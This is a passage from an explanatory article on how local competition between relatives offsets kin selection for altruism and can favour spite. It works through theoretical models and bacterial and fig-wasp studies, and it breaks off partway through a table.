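The last row is the island model with d = 0.2, and its 5 comes from Taylor's condition that b exceed Nc. Mixing up the two coefficients by using r = 0.26 in Frank's formula would give a threshold of 8.8 at a = 0.64, which wrongly implies that a large enough benefit could make it worthwhile to help another member. No benefit is large enough, because the offspring that lose their places include some of the actor's own, while the extra offspring are all the partner's.

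### Relatedness measured against competitors

According to Platt and Bever, theorists have put competition between relatives into Hamilton's rule in three ways. They have added it to the cost, subtracted it from the benefit, as Frank does, or changed the measure of relatedness. David Queller changed the measure of relatedness in 1994, showing that Hamilton's rule gives the right answer in a viscous population if one measures relatedness against the individuals with whom the actor competes locally.

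This takes only a rearrangement. Write q for the average relatedness to the actor of the offspring that lose their places. The condition −c + rb − q(b − c) > 0 is then equivalent to

b × (r − q)/(1 − q) > c,

which is Hamilton's rule with (r − q)/(1 − q) in place of r. The chance level is now the similarity of the average competitor to the actor, instead of that of a random member of the population.

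If the average competitor is a half-sibling, with a relatedness of 1/4 by the usual measure, a full sibling's relatedness relative to competitors falls from 1/2 to (1/2 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4) = 1/3. Selection then favours helping a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than three times what the altruist loses, instead of more than twice.

In the island model, a partner (another adult in the group) and the average competitor both have an ordinary relatedness of 0.26 to the actor, so the partner's relatedness measured against competitors is zero. If the whole group shares the benefit, the average recipient has an ordinary relatedness of 0.41, and its relatedness measured against competitors is (0.41 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) = 0.2, or 1/N. Kanwal and Gardner interpret a similar expression as the value of an individual's partners relative to its average competitor. Relatedness measured this way is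 negative if partners are less similar to the actor than its competitors are. Selection then does not favour helping them, even if helping does not reduce the actor's own fitness, and may favour harming them.

Unlike the other versions, Queller's measure makes explicit that kinship favours help only if the recipients are more closely related to the helper than the individuals harmed by the help are. It is harder to apply, however. A biologist can estimate ordinary relatedness from a pedigree or genetic markers, but measuring relatedness against competitors also requires knowing who competes with whom, and an animal's competitors are harder to identify than its siblings. All three versions lead to the same conclusion about any given act, so biologists can choose whichever is most convenient.

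### Can relatedness and competition vary independently?

The thresholds for a = 0.3 in the table above apply only if competition becomes less local while relatedness stays the same. This can't happen in the simple island model. With groups of five, a is 0.3 only if about 45 per cent of offspring disperse, and r is then 0.08 instead of 0.26. Selection doesn't favour helping another member at any ratio, including 6.3.

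Levin and West (2017), in *Kin Selection in the RNA World*, discuss this problem for what may have been the earliest form of life, RNA molecules that copied themselves and one another. They call a model open if it treats relatedness as a free parameter and closed if it derives it from the life cycle. Their open model has the same competition parameter, a, as Frank's, and cooperation can evolve in it whenever a is below 1, provided that relatedness and the benefit are high enough. But they point out that molecules which diffuse slowly stay near their own copies and also compete with them, so a and relatedness should rise together. They then closed a related model by specifying how many copies diffuse away and how many parents survive. This allowed them to show, as they couldn't with the open model, that cooperation is impossible in the closed model if all parents die after reproducing, however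 slow the diffusion.

An open model can also misjudge how much a change in conditions matters. Frank's example is dispersal, which kin competition itself favours. Hamilton and Robert May had shown in 1977 that parents with a site to themselves should send away more than half of their offspring even if most of those die on the way, because offspring that stay can only take places from their siblings. In Frank's generalisation, the proportion of offspring that should leave is

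(r − k)/(r − k²),

where k is the fraction of dispersers that die and r is the relatedness among those who compete at a site. With five asexual breeders per site and k = 0.1, about 60 per cent should leave, and r is 0.234. Now let k double to 0.2. If r stayed at 0.234, the formula would predict that dispersal falls to 18 per cent. But less dispersal makes neighbours more closely related, which strengthens the reason to leave. Once r has risen to 0.30, dispersal settles at 40 per cent. The open model gets the direction of the change right and makes it about twice as large as it should be.

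Frank would keep open models despite this. Biologists who have measured relatedness in several populations can use it to predict which populations should disperse more, without knowing how each value arose. Frank argues that such comparisons are the proper use of the theory, since costs and benefits are rarely known well enough to test an exact prediction. Cooper, Levin and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling relatedness and demography in social evolution*, likewise hold that the right amount of detail depends on a model's empirical purpose.

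Open models also suit experiments in which the researcher controls both relatedness and the scale of competition. Levin and West propose to grow RNA replicators in three ways: in a well-mixed solution, where relatedness is low and competition is global; on a surface, where relatedness is high and competition is local; and on beads that carry them far across a surface, where relatedness is high and competition is global. The open model predicts how much cooperation should evolve in each. For a wild population, a threshold such as 6.3 is of little use until a biologist can explain what keeps neighbours closely related while their offspring compete elsewhere. Taylor had already identified one candidate, help among young that have not yet dispersed.

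## What can separate helping from competing in natural populations?

In the island model, competition between relatives exactly cancels the benefit of helping them, but this result depends on a particular life cycle. Adults help one another after settling, breed once and die. Their offspring leave individually and at a fixed rate, and every group has the same number of places. Dropping almost any of these assumptions makes altruism possible, though not always because helpers compete less with those they help.

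The smallest change is to let the young help one another before they disperse. Taylor and Irwin (2000), in *Overlapping generations can promote altruistic behavior*, point out that the condition for help shared by the whole group stays the same, but the helper's own share of the benefit shrinks. In groups of five asexual mothers, b/c must still exceed 5. But if each mother has ten offspring, a young helper gets back only a fiftieth of the benefit it provides, whereas a mother who helped would get back a fifth. An act with b = 6 and c = 1 therefore returns only 0.12 to the young helper. Selection still favours the act because the helper's companions include its sisters, while many of the offspring it will later compete with are strangers.

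### Parents that survive

Taylor and Irwin mainly study overlapping generations. In their model, each adult survives to the next breeding season with probability u and keeps its place, and offspring compete only for the places of adults that died. If help raises the number of offspring and the whole group shares the benefit, selection favours it when

b/c > N − (N − 1) × 2hu / [(1 + h)(1 + u)].

Here h is the chance that an offspring competing in a group was born there, which is 1 − d if all dispersers survive the journey. In groups of five where a fifth of offspring disperse, the threshold ratio is 5 if all adults die, 3.8 if half survive, and 3.3 if nine in ten survive. Helping another member without sharing in the benefit is never worthwhile if all adults die, but it becomes worthwhile above a ratio of 12.9 if half survive.

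Altruism evolves here because partners become more closely related to the helper than competitors are. When two neighbours both survive, no immigrant takes either place, so they stay as closely related as they were. When half of the adults survive, the relatedness between two adults in a group rises from 0.26 to 0.37. The relatedness between a helper and the offspring that lose places rises only from 0.26 to 0.32, because immigrants compete for the vacant places as often as before. The overlap that Hauert and Miękisz emphasise doesn't change, since a helper's offspring meet its partners' offspring as often as in the island model.

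Help that keeps neighbours alive has the opposite effect. A survivor resembles an extra offspring that never disperses, so all the losses it causes fall on its own group. If half the adults survive, b/c must exceed 6.1, which is more than a fully mixed population requires. (Taylor and Irwin print the formula for this threshold with an extra factor of 2, which would make it 7.1, but their equations for relatedness and inclusive fitness don't produce that factor.) The threshold falls as adults live longer, but it reaches 5 only if they never die.

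The distinction may matter for social insects, whose queens often live longer than their workers. Biologists usually regard this as a consequence of social life. Taylor and Irwin, crediting a reviewer, suggest that long-lived breeders may sometimes have come first and made it easier for helpers to evolve, provided that the help increased how many offspring the queen had.

### Leaving together

In *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding* (2006), Gardner and West analysed a way for offspring to escape local competition without losing their relatives. In budding, relatives leave as a group, so they take their partners with them and compete with strangers. Kümmerli and colleagues tested the idea experimentally with bacteria in *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation* (2009).

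Rodrigues and Taylor (2018), in *Ecological and demographic correlates of cooperation from individual to budding dispersal*, give an explicit model. The offspring in each patch form buds of N adults, and each bud either stays or leaves for a random patch. The buds in a patch then compete as units, and one of them takes all N places. Afterwards, individuals move to other patches with probability m, which prevents groups from becoming clones. If every patch is habitable, the average relatedness within a group, including the actor itself, is

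R = 1 / [N − (N − 1)(1 − m)²].

The rate at which buds leave doesn't appear in this formula, so buds can disperse more without making group members less related. With N = 5, m = 0.2 and no deaths on the way, the value that b/c must exceed is:

| Proportion of buds that leave | Whole group shares the benefit | Benefit goes to another member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | no ratio suffices |
| 0.2 | 5 | no ratio suffices |
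| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

If offspring left singly, every value in the middle column would be 5, and no ratio would be high enough in the last. When all buds leave, the thresholds are the same as under fully global competition. But the first row shows that budding favours altruism only if competing buds are less likely to be native than individuals are to stay put afterwards. Otherwise, individuals moving alone reduce relatedness by more than budding relaxes competition.

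This is the clearest support so far for the claim that cooperators benefit from having different partners and competitors, because relatedness stays constant while competition changes. It also implies that cooperation should generally decline when more buds die on the way, since fewer immigrants then reach each patch and competition becomes more local. Many biologists have instead expected cooperation where leaving home is risky. Rodrigues and Taylor list species that don't fit that expectation, including western gorillas, white-winged choughs and long-tailed tits, in which cooperation occurs alongside immigration and the immigrants are often one another's relatives. These observations show that kin move together, but not that moving together caused them to cooperate.

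### Leaving when it is crowded

Offspring may also respond to how crowded their birthplace is. In Kanwal and Gardner's model, the young first help one another survive, which makes groups with more altruists more crowded, and then decide whether to leave. Selection favours what Bernard Crespi and Peter Taylor had called the constant non-disperser principle, under which the same number of young stay in every group and the rest leave. Altruism therefore adds only to the number who leave, so it does not increase competition among relatives at home.

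The remaining loss is that some dispersers die. If k is the fraction that die and R is now the average relatedness among the young in a group, selection favours altruism when

c/b < (R − k²) / (1 − k²).

Both R and the dispersal rate follow from k and the size of the group. For groups of five breeders:

| Fraction of dispersers that die, k | Offspring that disperse | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
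| 0.1 | 60% | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 2.0 |

With a fixed dispersal rate, the last column would be 5 in every row. When dispersal depends on crowding, altruism evolves more easily in populations whose members move less, as Hamilton originally proposed. Kanwal and Gardner also simulated populations of 50,000 breeders in which altruism and the response to crowding evolved together, and found the same relationship. Costly dispersal has the opposite effect here to the one it has under budding, so predicting its effect in a particular species requires knowing how the young leave.

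The result holds only if offspring leave crowded groups more readily than uncrowded ones. If they preferred crowded groups, they would intensify competition among relatives, and altruism would evolve less easily than in the island model.

Prigent and Mullon let dispersal depend on how many adults in the parents' group cooperated. In one of their examples, each cooperator gives up 0.3 to produce a benefit of 1, which four adults share. A cooperator gets back only 0.25, so cooperation can't evolve if dispersal is unconditional. But it often spreads to the whole population if offspring initially leave a group with one cooperator more readily than a group with none. Their departure from cooperative groups relieves competition among kin.

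The share of dispersers that die also matters. In simulations with 125 groups, the population stayed uncooperative when 5 per cent of dispersers died. When 85 per cent died, it switched back and forth between full cooperation and full defection, and spent longer cooperating. The switches occur because, in a population of defectors, selection can't act on how offspring would respond to cooperators, so that response drifts at random until it happens to favour cooperation.

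### Room to grow

All these models keep the number of breeding places in a group fixed. If help enables an area to support more individuals, the extra offspring need not displace anyone nearby. Platt and Bever argue that this applies to many bacteria, whose shared secretions allow a colony to expand. They extend Hamilton's rule with two terms for the size of the group before its members disperse. Selection favours the behaviour when

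rb − c + g(e₁ + re₂) > 0,

where g is the effect of one more group member on an individual's fitness, e₁ is the effect of the actor's own genes on group size, and e₂ is the effect of its neighbours' genes.

If r = 1/4, b = 3 and c = 1, the sum without the group-size terms is −0.25. If e₁ and e₂ are both 3 and each additional member raises fitness by 0.1, the group-size terms add 0.375, which brings the sum to 0.125, and selection favours cooperation. If crowding means that each additional member lowers fitness by 0.1, the terms subtract 0.375 instead. A biologist can use the formula to identify what to measure, but g is a free number, like Frank's scale of competition, so the formula doesn't explain when a larger group is an advantage.

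*Empty sites can promote altruistic behavior* (Alizon and Taylor, 2008) derives the advantage of altruism from the life cycle. In its model, each patch has ten sites, some of them empty. Adults die at a constant rate, and a patch's empty sites fill faster when more offspring compete there. A mother's extra offspring therefore speed up the filling of sites without reducing her neighbours' chances. Dispersal evolves to an all-or-nothing rule in which offspring stay if five or fewer sites are occupied and leave if six or more are.

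In patches with six or more occupants, helping a neighbour is favoured exactly when Hamilton's rb > c holds. In emptier patches, helping has one small extra disadvantage, because each newcomer crowds the patch and slightly lowers everyone's prospects. Altruism evolves most easily at six occupants, because neighbours are still closely related, such patches having grown mostly from their own offspring, and the extra young leave at that size.

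Vacancies alone wouldn't separate helping from competing. If sites became available at a fixed rate and neighbours competed for them, one mother's extra offspring would still reduce the chances of her neighbours' offspring. Alizon and Taylor conclude that reproduction has to be more local than the regulation of numbers. Taylor and Irwin add a similar condition for groups that grow. Altruists who make their group 5 per cent larger gain an advantage if the number of immigrants stays the same, but not if it also rises by 5 per cent.

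Random fluctuations in group size can restrict this route further, as Lehmann, Perrin and Rousset (2006) found in *Population demography and the evolution of helping behaviors*. When mothers had too few offspring to fill the group, the conditions for helping to evolve were stringent unless small groups suffered an extra disadvantage. When mothers had more than enough offspring, helping could evolve only if it reduced the competition caused by crowding.

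### Help and competition over different distances

A continuous habitat may have no distinct groups, but help and competition can still reach different distances. *Competition for resources may reinforce the evolution of altruism* (van Baalen and Yamauchi, 2019) models immobile organisms, such as plants or corals, on a grid. Each individual lowers the death rate of its immediate neighbours but reduces its own chance of survival by doing so. To reproduce, it needs a unit of food on an adjacent site, and its offspring takes that site. Food appears at random and drifts across the grid, so an individual that uses it up deprives others further away than the neighbours it helps.

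In one simulation on 40,000 sites, the residents raised their own death rate by 1 per cent to help their neighbours, and a mutant strain raised its own by 8 per cent. The benefit was ten times the cost, so a mutant with four mutant neighbours died at 0.60 times the basic rate, and a resident with four resident neighbours at 0.92 times. Clusters of mutants grew and displaced the residents, although the equations for a fully mixed population predict that such altruists die out.

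Competition for food contributes to this separation by keeping clusters of relatives apart. If organisms competed only for space, they would fill nearly all of it, and clusters would touch. A dense cluster that eats the surrounding food leaves a gap, which makes it harder for other strains to exploit its members. The model in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (2022) also gives help and competition separate ranges, but its organisms move. Selection between groups then arises even though the model doesn't divide the population into groups.

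### Neighbours of unequal rank

Taylor's cancellation also requires that all adults in a group have equal prospects. Rodrigues and Gardner (2023), in *Transmission of social status drives cooperation and offspring philopatry*, modelled groups in which high-ranking mothers have more offspring than low-ranking ones. If the offspring of both kinds of mother are equally likely to attain high rank, selection favours low-ranking mothers that help high-ranking ones, and high-ranking mothers that harm low-ranking ones.

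This is because extra competition doesn't harm all mothers equally. Most of the young that remain in the patch belong to high-ranking mothers, so these mothers lose most when a neighbour has more offspring, while low-ranking mothers have few young to lose. The cancellation returns when all mothers have equally many offspring and rank isn't inherited. If high rank passes from mother to offspring, low-ranking mothers help even without a difference in fecundity, because their high-ranking relatives' young are more likely to win a place. Who competes with whom can differ between two members of the same group, and a single number for the scale of competition can't capture this difference.

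### Does competition among defectors favour altruists?

In all these accounts, competition with relatives is an obstacle for altruists to avoid. Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, dispute this, arguing that theorists have counted the harm competition does to altruists but overlooked the harm it does to everyone else. In the donation game, two defectors get 0 each, as if they had never met, whereas in a crowded habitat they would compete and both lose something.

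Doncaster and colleagues therefore give two defectors a payoff of −f each and leave the other payoffs unchanged. Their condition for altruism depends on how the loss arises. If each defector loses f by retreating from the other, altruists do better when

rb > c − f.

If each loses f because the other displaces it, the condition is r(b + f) > c. With b = c = 0.4, altruism can't spread at any degree of relatedness when f is 0. If defectors retreat, it spreads when r exceeds 1/4 for f = 0.3, and at any positive relatedness for f = 0.4.

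Both conditions are Hamilton's rule with the cost and benefit measured relative to fighting. In the first, an altruist gives up c but avoids a fight that would have cost it f. In the second, it gives its partner b and also refrains from taking f. The result therefore depends on altruists avoiding a loss that defectors suffer. If every encounter costs f regardless of who takes part, f cancels out and the condition is again rb > c. Doncaster and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that anyone can separate the cost of altruism from the cost of competition, and prefer to use the payoffs an observer could measure.

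Their calculation also leaves out the offspring that the extra ones displace. Including them changes the result, because in Taylor's island model the sum for helping another member was −c(1 − r), whatever the benefit. Raising the benefit from b to b + f therefore doesn't change the sum, and altruism can't spread if defectors displace each other. If defectors retreat, it can't spread unless f exceeds c, and then a helper does better than the defectors around it even if it never meets another helper. Doncaster and colleagues don't count that as altruism, and describe the defectors as parasites living off the helper.

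The argument is still a useful warning for fieldwork, because an animal that appears to lose a lot by helping might have lost nearly as much if it hadn't helped. But the helper's advantage comes from avoiding a fight, and crowding that affects everyone equally gives altruists no such advantage.

### Competition between groups

Cooperators can also gain when whole groups compete. Defectors have more offspring than cooperators within each group, but groups with more cooperators may split more often or conquer others. If a successful group is equally likely to replace any group in the population, its members are on average no more related to the losers than to the population as a whole. Most models of group selection assume this kind of global competition.

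Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, examined what happens if groups compete mainly with their neighbours. In their model, m groups of n individuals form a ring. At each step, one of three events occurs:

- An individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the same group. Cooperators are less likely to reproduce, in proportion to a cost c.
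- A group produces a copy of itself, which replaces a group. The chance of this rises in proportion to b times the group's share of cooperators.
- Two individuals from neighbouring groups change places.

Under local competition, the copy replaces the group to the left or right of its parent. (With probability 1/m, it replaces its parent, which changes nothing.) Under global competition, every group is equally likely to die, and the groups between the parent and the gap each move one position to make room for the copy beside its parent. The two versions differ in which groups die, but in both, copies start out next to their parents, so neighbouring groups tend to be related.

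Let R₀ be an individual's average relatedness to its own group, including itself, and R₁ its relatedness to a neighbouring group, both measured against the whole population. Akdeniz and van Veelen set the rates so that an individual is as likely to die through individual as through group reproduction. For weak selection, cooperation then spreads under global competition if

b/c > (1 − R₀) / R₀,

and under local competition, apart from a factor m/(m − 1), if

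b/c > (1 − R₀) / (R₀ − R₁).

Subtracting R₁ accounts for the same cancellation, this time between groups rather than individuals. A cooperative group that expands locally displaces neighbouring groups, which contain many cooperators related to its own. The cancellation is incomplete as long as members of neighbouring groups are less closely related to each other than members of the same group are.

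When there are 50 groups of ten and one event in ten is a migration, R₀ is 0.68 under global competition, and cooperation evolves if b/c exceeds about 0.5. Under local competition, R₀ is 0.81, R₁ is 0.71, and the threshold is about 2.0. (These thresholds can be below 1 because b is the gain to a whole group, so they aren't comparable with those above.) Cooperation is therefore harder to evolve under local competition, even though group members are more closely related. Adding groups widens the gap between the thresholds, because the global one falls towards 0 while the local one levels off at about 1.8 in this example.

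Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the local threshold is higher whenever there are more than three groups, and their simulations with somewhat stronger selection produced a similar gap. The gap disappears if migration is so rare that nearly every group contains only cooperators or only defectors, or so frequent that neighbours are hardly related.

A ring is an artificial arrangement, but Shilluk settlements along the west bank of the Nile come close to a line. Their feuds are usually between direct neighbours. The Enga of Papua New Guinea also fight wars within their own ethnic group. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect populations in which all groups compete equally to be much harder to find.

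To judge whether group selection could have favoured cooperation in humans and other primates, biologists commonly measure F_ST, the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, which corresponds to R₀ in the model. They then take (1 − F_ST)/F_ST as the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs. In the example with local competition, an F_ST of 0.81 would suggest a threshold of 0.24, about an eighth of the true one. Measuring the group benefit directly doesn't fully solve the problem, because a cooperative group grows less when its neighbours are also cooperative, so its growth understates what its members contribute. A sound estimate would also require data on how closely related neighbouring groups are and how cooperative their members are.

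## What happens to help and harm when bacteria and wasps compete locally?

In most wild populations, neighbours are both close relatives and close competitors, so a biologist who finds little cooperation among them can't easily tell why. In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling varied relatedness and the scale of competition separately in test tubes of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis.

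### Sharing iron

Bacteria need iron, but most iron in the environment is insoluble, and animals withhold theirs from parasites. *P. aeruginosa* therefore releases siderophores, molecules that bind iron and make it available to any cell nearby. The main siderophore, pyoverdin, is green, so producers form green colonies on a plate and mutants that don't make it form white ones, which makes the two easy to count.

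Griffin's team first checked that making pyoverdin slows a cell's own growth and helps other cells. In an iron-rich medium, where cells don't need siderophores, the mutants outgrew the producers. The team then made iron scarce by adding transferrin, a human protein that binds it. Cultures with producers grew denser than cultures without them, and mutants grew denser alongside producers than alone. The mutants are therefore cheats, which benefit from siderophores without giving up growth to make them.

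Each experimental population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of producers and cheats. To create high relatedness, the team started each tube from a single clone, so six tubes held only producers and six only cheats. To create lower relatedness, they used two clones per tube. After the cultures had grown for 24 hours, or about seven generations, the team spread them on plates and picked colonies to start the next tubes.

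The team set the scale of competition by how it picked colonies. For global competition, it mixed all 12 cultures before plating, so a tube with twice as many cells supplied about twice as many colonies. For local competition, it took the same number of colonies from every tube, so a strain could gain colonies only if others in its own tube lost them. The team ran four populations in each of the four treatments for six rounds, or about 42 generations.

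Invented numbers show what to expect. Suppose a tube of producers yields 2 units of cells, a tube of cheats yields 1, and a tube with equal numbers of both yields 1.5, a third of them producers. The percentage of producers would then change as follows:

| Treatment | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clone per tube, global competition | 50 | 67 | 80 |
| One clone per tube, local competition | 50 | 50 | 50 |
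| Two clones per tube, global competition | 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Two clones per tube, local competition | 50 | 33 | 26 |

In the first round, all the two-clone tubes hold the same mixture and are equally productive, so the scale of competition makes no difference. By the second round, two producer clones have ended up together by chance in about one tube in nine. These tubes yield the most cells, which is an advantage only if competition is global.

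The real populations followed this pattern. When each tube held one clone, producers increased under global competition, but the proportions didn't change significantly under local competition. When each tube held two clones, cheats increased under both, though producers did better under global competition. Relatedness had less effect on the proportion of producers when competition was local (p = 0.019 for the interaction). Together, relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction explained 94 per cent of the variation in that proportion.

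Frank's condition for altruism, r[b − a(b − c)] > c, predicts the interaction because it multiplies relatedness, r, by a quantity that shrinks as competition becomes more local. With b = 3 and c = 1, that quantity falls from 3 under fully global competition to 1 under fully local competition, so a given increase in relatedness raises the left side of the condition by only a third as much.

One of the four results was built into the design. When every tube holds a single clone and supplies equally many colonies, producers and cheats each found the same share of new tubes as before, so neither strain can gain and the treatment is effectively a control. Comparing the two-clone treatments is more informative, because the strains compete within tubes in both, but only under global competition can a productive tube also export its extra cells.

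### Dispersing alone or in groups

Griffin's team controlled relatedness and competition directly, but in nature both depend on how organisms disperse. Kümmerli and colleagues therefore varied how *P. aeruginosa* dispersed, again using siderophores as the cooperative trait. Limited dispersal didn't favour cooperation, because it increased both relatedness and competition between relatives. Cooperation evolved when the bacteria dispersed in groups, which kept relatives together while making competition more global.

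The first result fits Taylor's exact cancellation but can't confirm that it is exact, because an experiment could easily miss a small remaining effect. The second agrees with the budding models and is stronger evidence that separating partners from competitors matters.

A much longer experiment seems to show the opposite. According to the University of Zurich, Figueiredo, Wagner and Kümmerli followed pyoverdin production for 1,200 generations in nine environments and found particularly strong selection for cooperation where individual cells dispersed less. The two results needn't conflict, because a producer may recover more of its own siderophores where cells and their surroundings mix less. In Taylor's model, helping is worthwhile if the actor gets a large enough share of the benefit, however local competition is. Increased cooperation in one trait also sometimes came with the loss of another,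 so more pyoverdin doesn't necessarily mean that the bacteria became more cooperative overall.

### Brothers in a fig

Fig wasps provide a natural example of completely local competition. They develop inside figs, and in many species the males are wingless. These males mate and die in the fig where they grew up, while the females fly off to lay their eggs in other figs. In some species, the males have armoured bodies and mandibles that can cut off a rival's head, whereas in others they hardly fight. In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin use fig wasps as an extreme example of competition between relatives that cancels kin selection for altruism.

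Hamilton suggested in 1979 that males should fight less in species where rivals are more closely related. If only one female wasp lays eggs in a fig, all the males in it are brothers, and the more females lay there, the more often males meet unrelated males. Stuart West and four colleagues tested this in 2001 by comparing 25 wasp species from seven kinds of Malaysian fig.

The researchers collected figs that were almost ripe, waited for the females to leave, and scored the males' injuries on a scale from 0 to 8. A lost antenna scored half a point, and the most severe injuries, such as a lost head, scored 8. Species averages ranged from 0.05 to 5.5. They estimated relatedness from the proportion of males, because fig wasps produce a smaller share of sons when fewer mothers use the same fig.

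Comparing all 25 species directly would have been misleading. Pollinating species generally have large broods of closely related males that don't fight violently, while the other species often have smaller broods, less related males and more fighting. Species within each subfamily resemble one another through common ancestry, and subfamily alone explained more than half of the variation in fighting. The researchers therefore reconstructed the wasps' family tree and made 16 comparisons between related branches.

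Differences in relatedness explained only 6 per cent of the variation in average injury, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Differences in the number of females per fig explained 28 per cent (p = 0.03), with more injuries where females were scarcer, as expected if males fight harder when each mating is worth more. The pattern was weaker for the share of males with the most severe injuries, and the link between that share and the number of females was significant only when the researchers left out the comparisons among pollinators.

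Queller's way of measuring relatedness, against competitors, explains why kinship might not matter here. Imagine five males in a fig, and let brothers have an ordinary relatedness of 1/2. If all five are brothers, a male's average relatedness to the group, including himself, is 0.6. His relatedness to a rival, measured against that average, is

(0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = −1/4.

If none of the males are brothers, the average relatedness is 0.2, and a male's relatedness to a rival is (0 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), which is again −1/4. A male that can't tell brothers from strangers therefore has the same reason to fight in both figs. If he spares a brother, that brother takes matings from other brothers.

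The finding is still weaker evidence than the bacterial experiments. Sixteen comparisons may be too few to detect a moderate effect of relatedness, and the relatedness estimates depend on the theory that links relatedness to sex ratios. Males could also differ in whom they attack without this showing up in average injury. If two of a male's four rivals are brothers, his relatedness is 0.17 to each brother and −0.67 to each stranger, so he should attack the strangers if he can recognise his brothers.

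Cook, Reuter and colleagues suggest in *Fighting in fig wasps* that males might not kill their brothers either because brothers rarely share a fig or because they avoid fighting one another. Males may instead kill their brothers because competition outweighs kinship or because they don't recognise them as brothers. Brothers do fight in some pollinating species, which Nelson and Greeff find surprising because mothers in these species already reduce competition between their sons by producing few of them. If males recognised kin, they would fight most where brothers and strangers mix, and *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* reports this pattern.

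### When does harm pay?

Selection can favour harming a negatively related individual, even when doing so reduces the actor's own survival or reproduction, because the victim's competitors take the places it loses and are more likely than the victim to carry the actor's genes.

Hamilton recognised this possibility but thought that it mattered only in tiny populations, and he called spite the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". Without kin recognition, an individual's average relatedness to the others in a population of N is −1/(N − 1), which is −1/4 among five individuals but only about −0.01 among 100. Gardner and West pointed out that the relevant N is the number of individuals competing with one another, which can be small even in an enormous population if competition is local.

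Their condition for spite is

R₁B + R₂D > C.

C is the fitness the actor loses, B is the effect on the victim's fitness, which is negative, and D is any direct fitness benefit to a third party. R₁ and R₂ are the actor's relatedness to the victim and the third party, both measured against the average competitor. If no third party benefits directly, the second term is zero, and selection can favor harm only if R₁ is negative.

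Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, calculates R₁ for bacteria that make bacteriocins, toxins that mainly kill other strains of the same species. The producer's clones are immune because they carry an immunity gene next to the toxin gene. Let k be the proportion of clones among the cells within the toxin's reach, and a the proportion of competition that takes place there. A proportion ak of the producer's competitors are then clones, with a relatedness of 1. Relatedness to all competitors must average zero, so for the other cells it is

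R₁ = −ak/(1 − ak).

If half of the cells in reach are clones, the toxin must do the following harm to be worthwhile:

| Proportion of competition that is local, a | Relatedness to victims, R₁ | Harm needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | −1/3 | more than 3 |
| 0.1 | −1/19 | more than 19 |
| 0 | 0 | no amount suffices |

A higher proportion of clones makes R₁ more negative but leaves fewer victims. Suppose half of the competition is local, and a toxin with a cost of 1 does 10 units of harm if all the cells in reach are susceptible, and proportionately less if some are immune. If 10 per cent of the cells are clones, the harm is worth 0.47 to the producer, which is less than the cost. The value rises to 1.67 with 50 per cent clones and falls to 0.82 with 90 per cent. Spite is therefore most favoured at intermediate relatedness, whereas indiscriminate help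 is most favoured at high relatedness.

Boyd argued in 1982 that harm is often selfish rather than spiteful, because the actor gains from weaker competition. Gardner and West instead count this gain as part of the actor's negative relatedness to the victim. The term "spite" is least controversial when the actor can't gain anything for itself, as with some bacteria that burst when they release their toxins, so that only their surviving relatives can benefit.

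Gardner also suggests an example among parasitic wasps whose eggs divide into many genetically identical larvae inside a host insect. Typically one male and one female egg develop in a host, producing a group of identical brothers and a group of identical sisters that compete for food. Some larvae, mostly female, develop early, never become adults, and kill siblings of the opposite sex. Because competition is local, those siblings can still be less related to the killer than its average competitor is.

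Patel et al. (2020) describe the usual argument that spite requires a way to direct harm at less similar individuals. Bacteriocins meet this requirement even if a cell cannot recognise its relatives, because the immunity gene protects them.

### A test with toxins

In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2011), Inglis, Roberts and colleagues repeated the design of Griffin's experiment with a toxin instead of a siderophore. One strain made the toxin, a bacteriocin called pyocin S2, and the other was sensitive to it. Each population began with equal numbers of both strains. The researchers again started tubes from one or two clones and either mixed the cultures before choosing colonies or removed the advantage of productive tubes. They grew the cultures for ten hours per round, transferred them five times and replicated the experiment six times.

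The strains differed in more than the toxin, so the researchers also tested a mutant of the producer that lacked pyocin S2. In separate tubes, the sensitive strain grew faster than the producer but not faster than the mutant, which suggests that making the toxin slows growth. In shared tubes, the producer had a large advantage over the sensitive strain, whereas the mutant and the sensitive strain did about equally well. The toxin therefore accounts for most of the producer's advantage.

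The results were close to a mirror image of those for siderophores:

| Treatment | Siderophore producers | Toxin producers |
|---|---|---|
| One clone per tube, global competition | Increased | Died out |
| One clone per tube, local competition | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two clones per tube, global competition | Decreased | Increased |
| Two clones per tube, local competition | Decreased | Increased |

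Toxin producers did better on average with two clones per tube (p < 0.0001) and under local competition (p < 0.015). Unlike Griffin's team, Inglis and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two factors.

The evidence that local competition favours harm is weaker than these averages suggest. The scale of competition tended to matter more when each tube held one clone, but producers and sensitive cells never met in those tubes, so the toxin had no victims. Producers there were at a disadvantage under global competition only because they grew more slowly, and local competition removed that disadvantage. Toxin producers clearly benefited from having victims within reach, but it is less certain that they also gained more from each victim when competition was local.

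The starting proportions made such a gain hard to detect. In the researchers' own model, let p be the proportion of producers, c the growth a producer gives up and h the growth a sensitive cell loses to the toxin. With two clones per tube, the producers' advantage is approximately

(1 − p)[a(c + h)/2 + (1 − a)ph − c].

For a cost of 1 per cent and a loss of 10 per cent, this gives:

| Producers at the start | Advantage if competition is local | Advantage if competition is global |
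|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | −0.9% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

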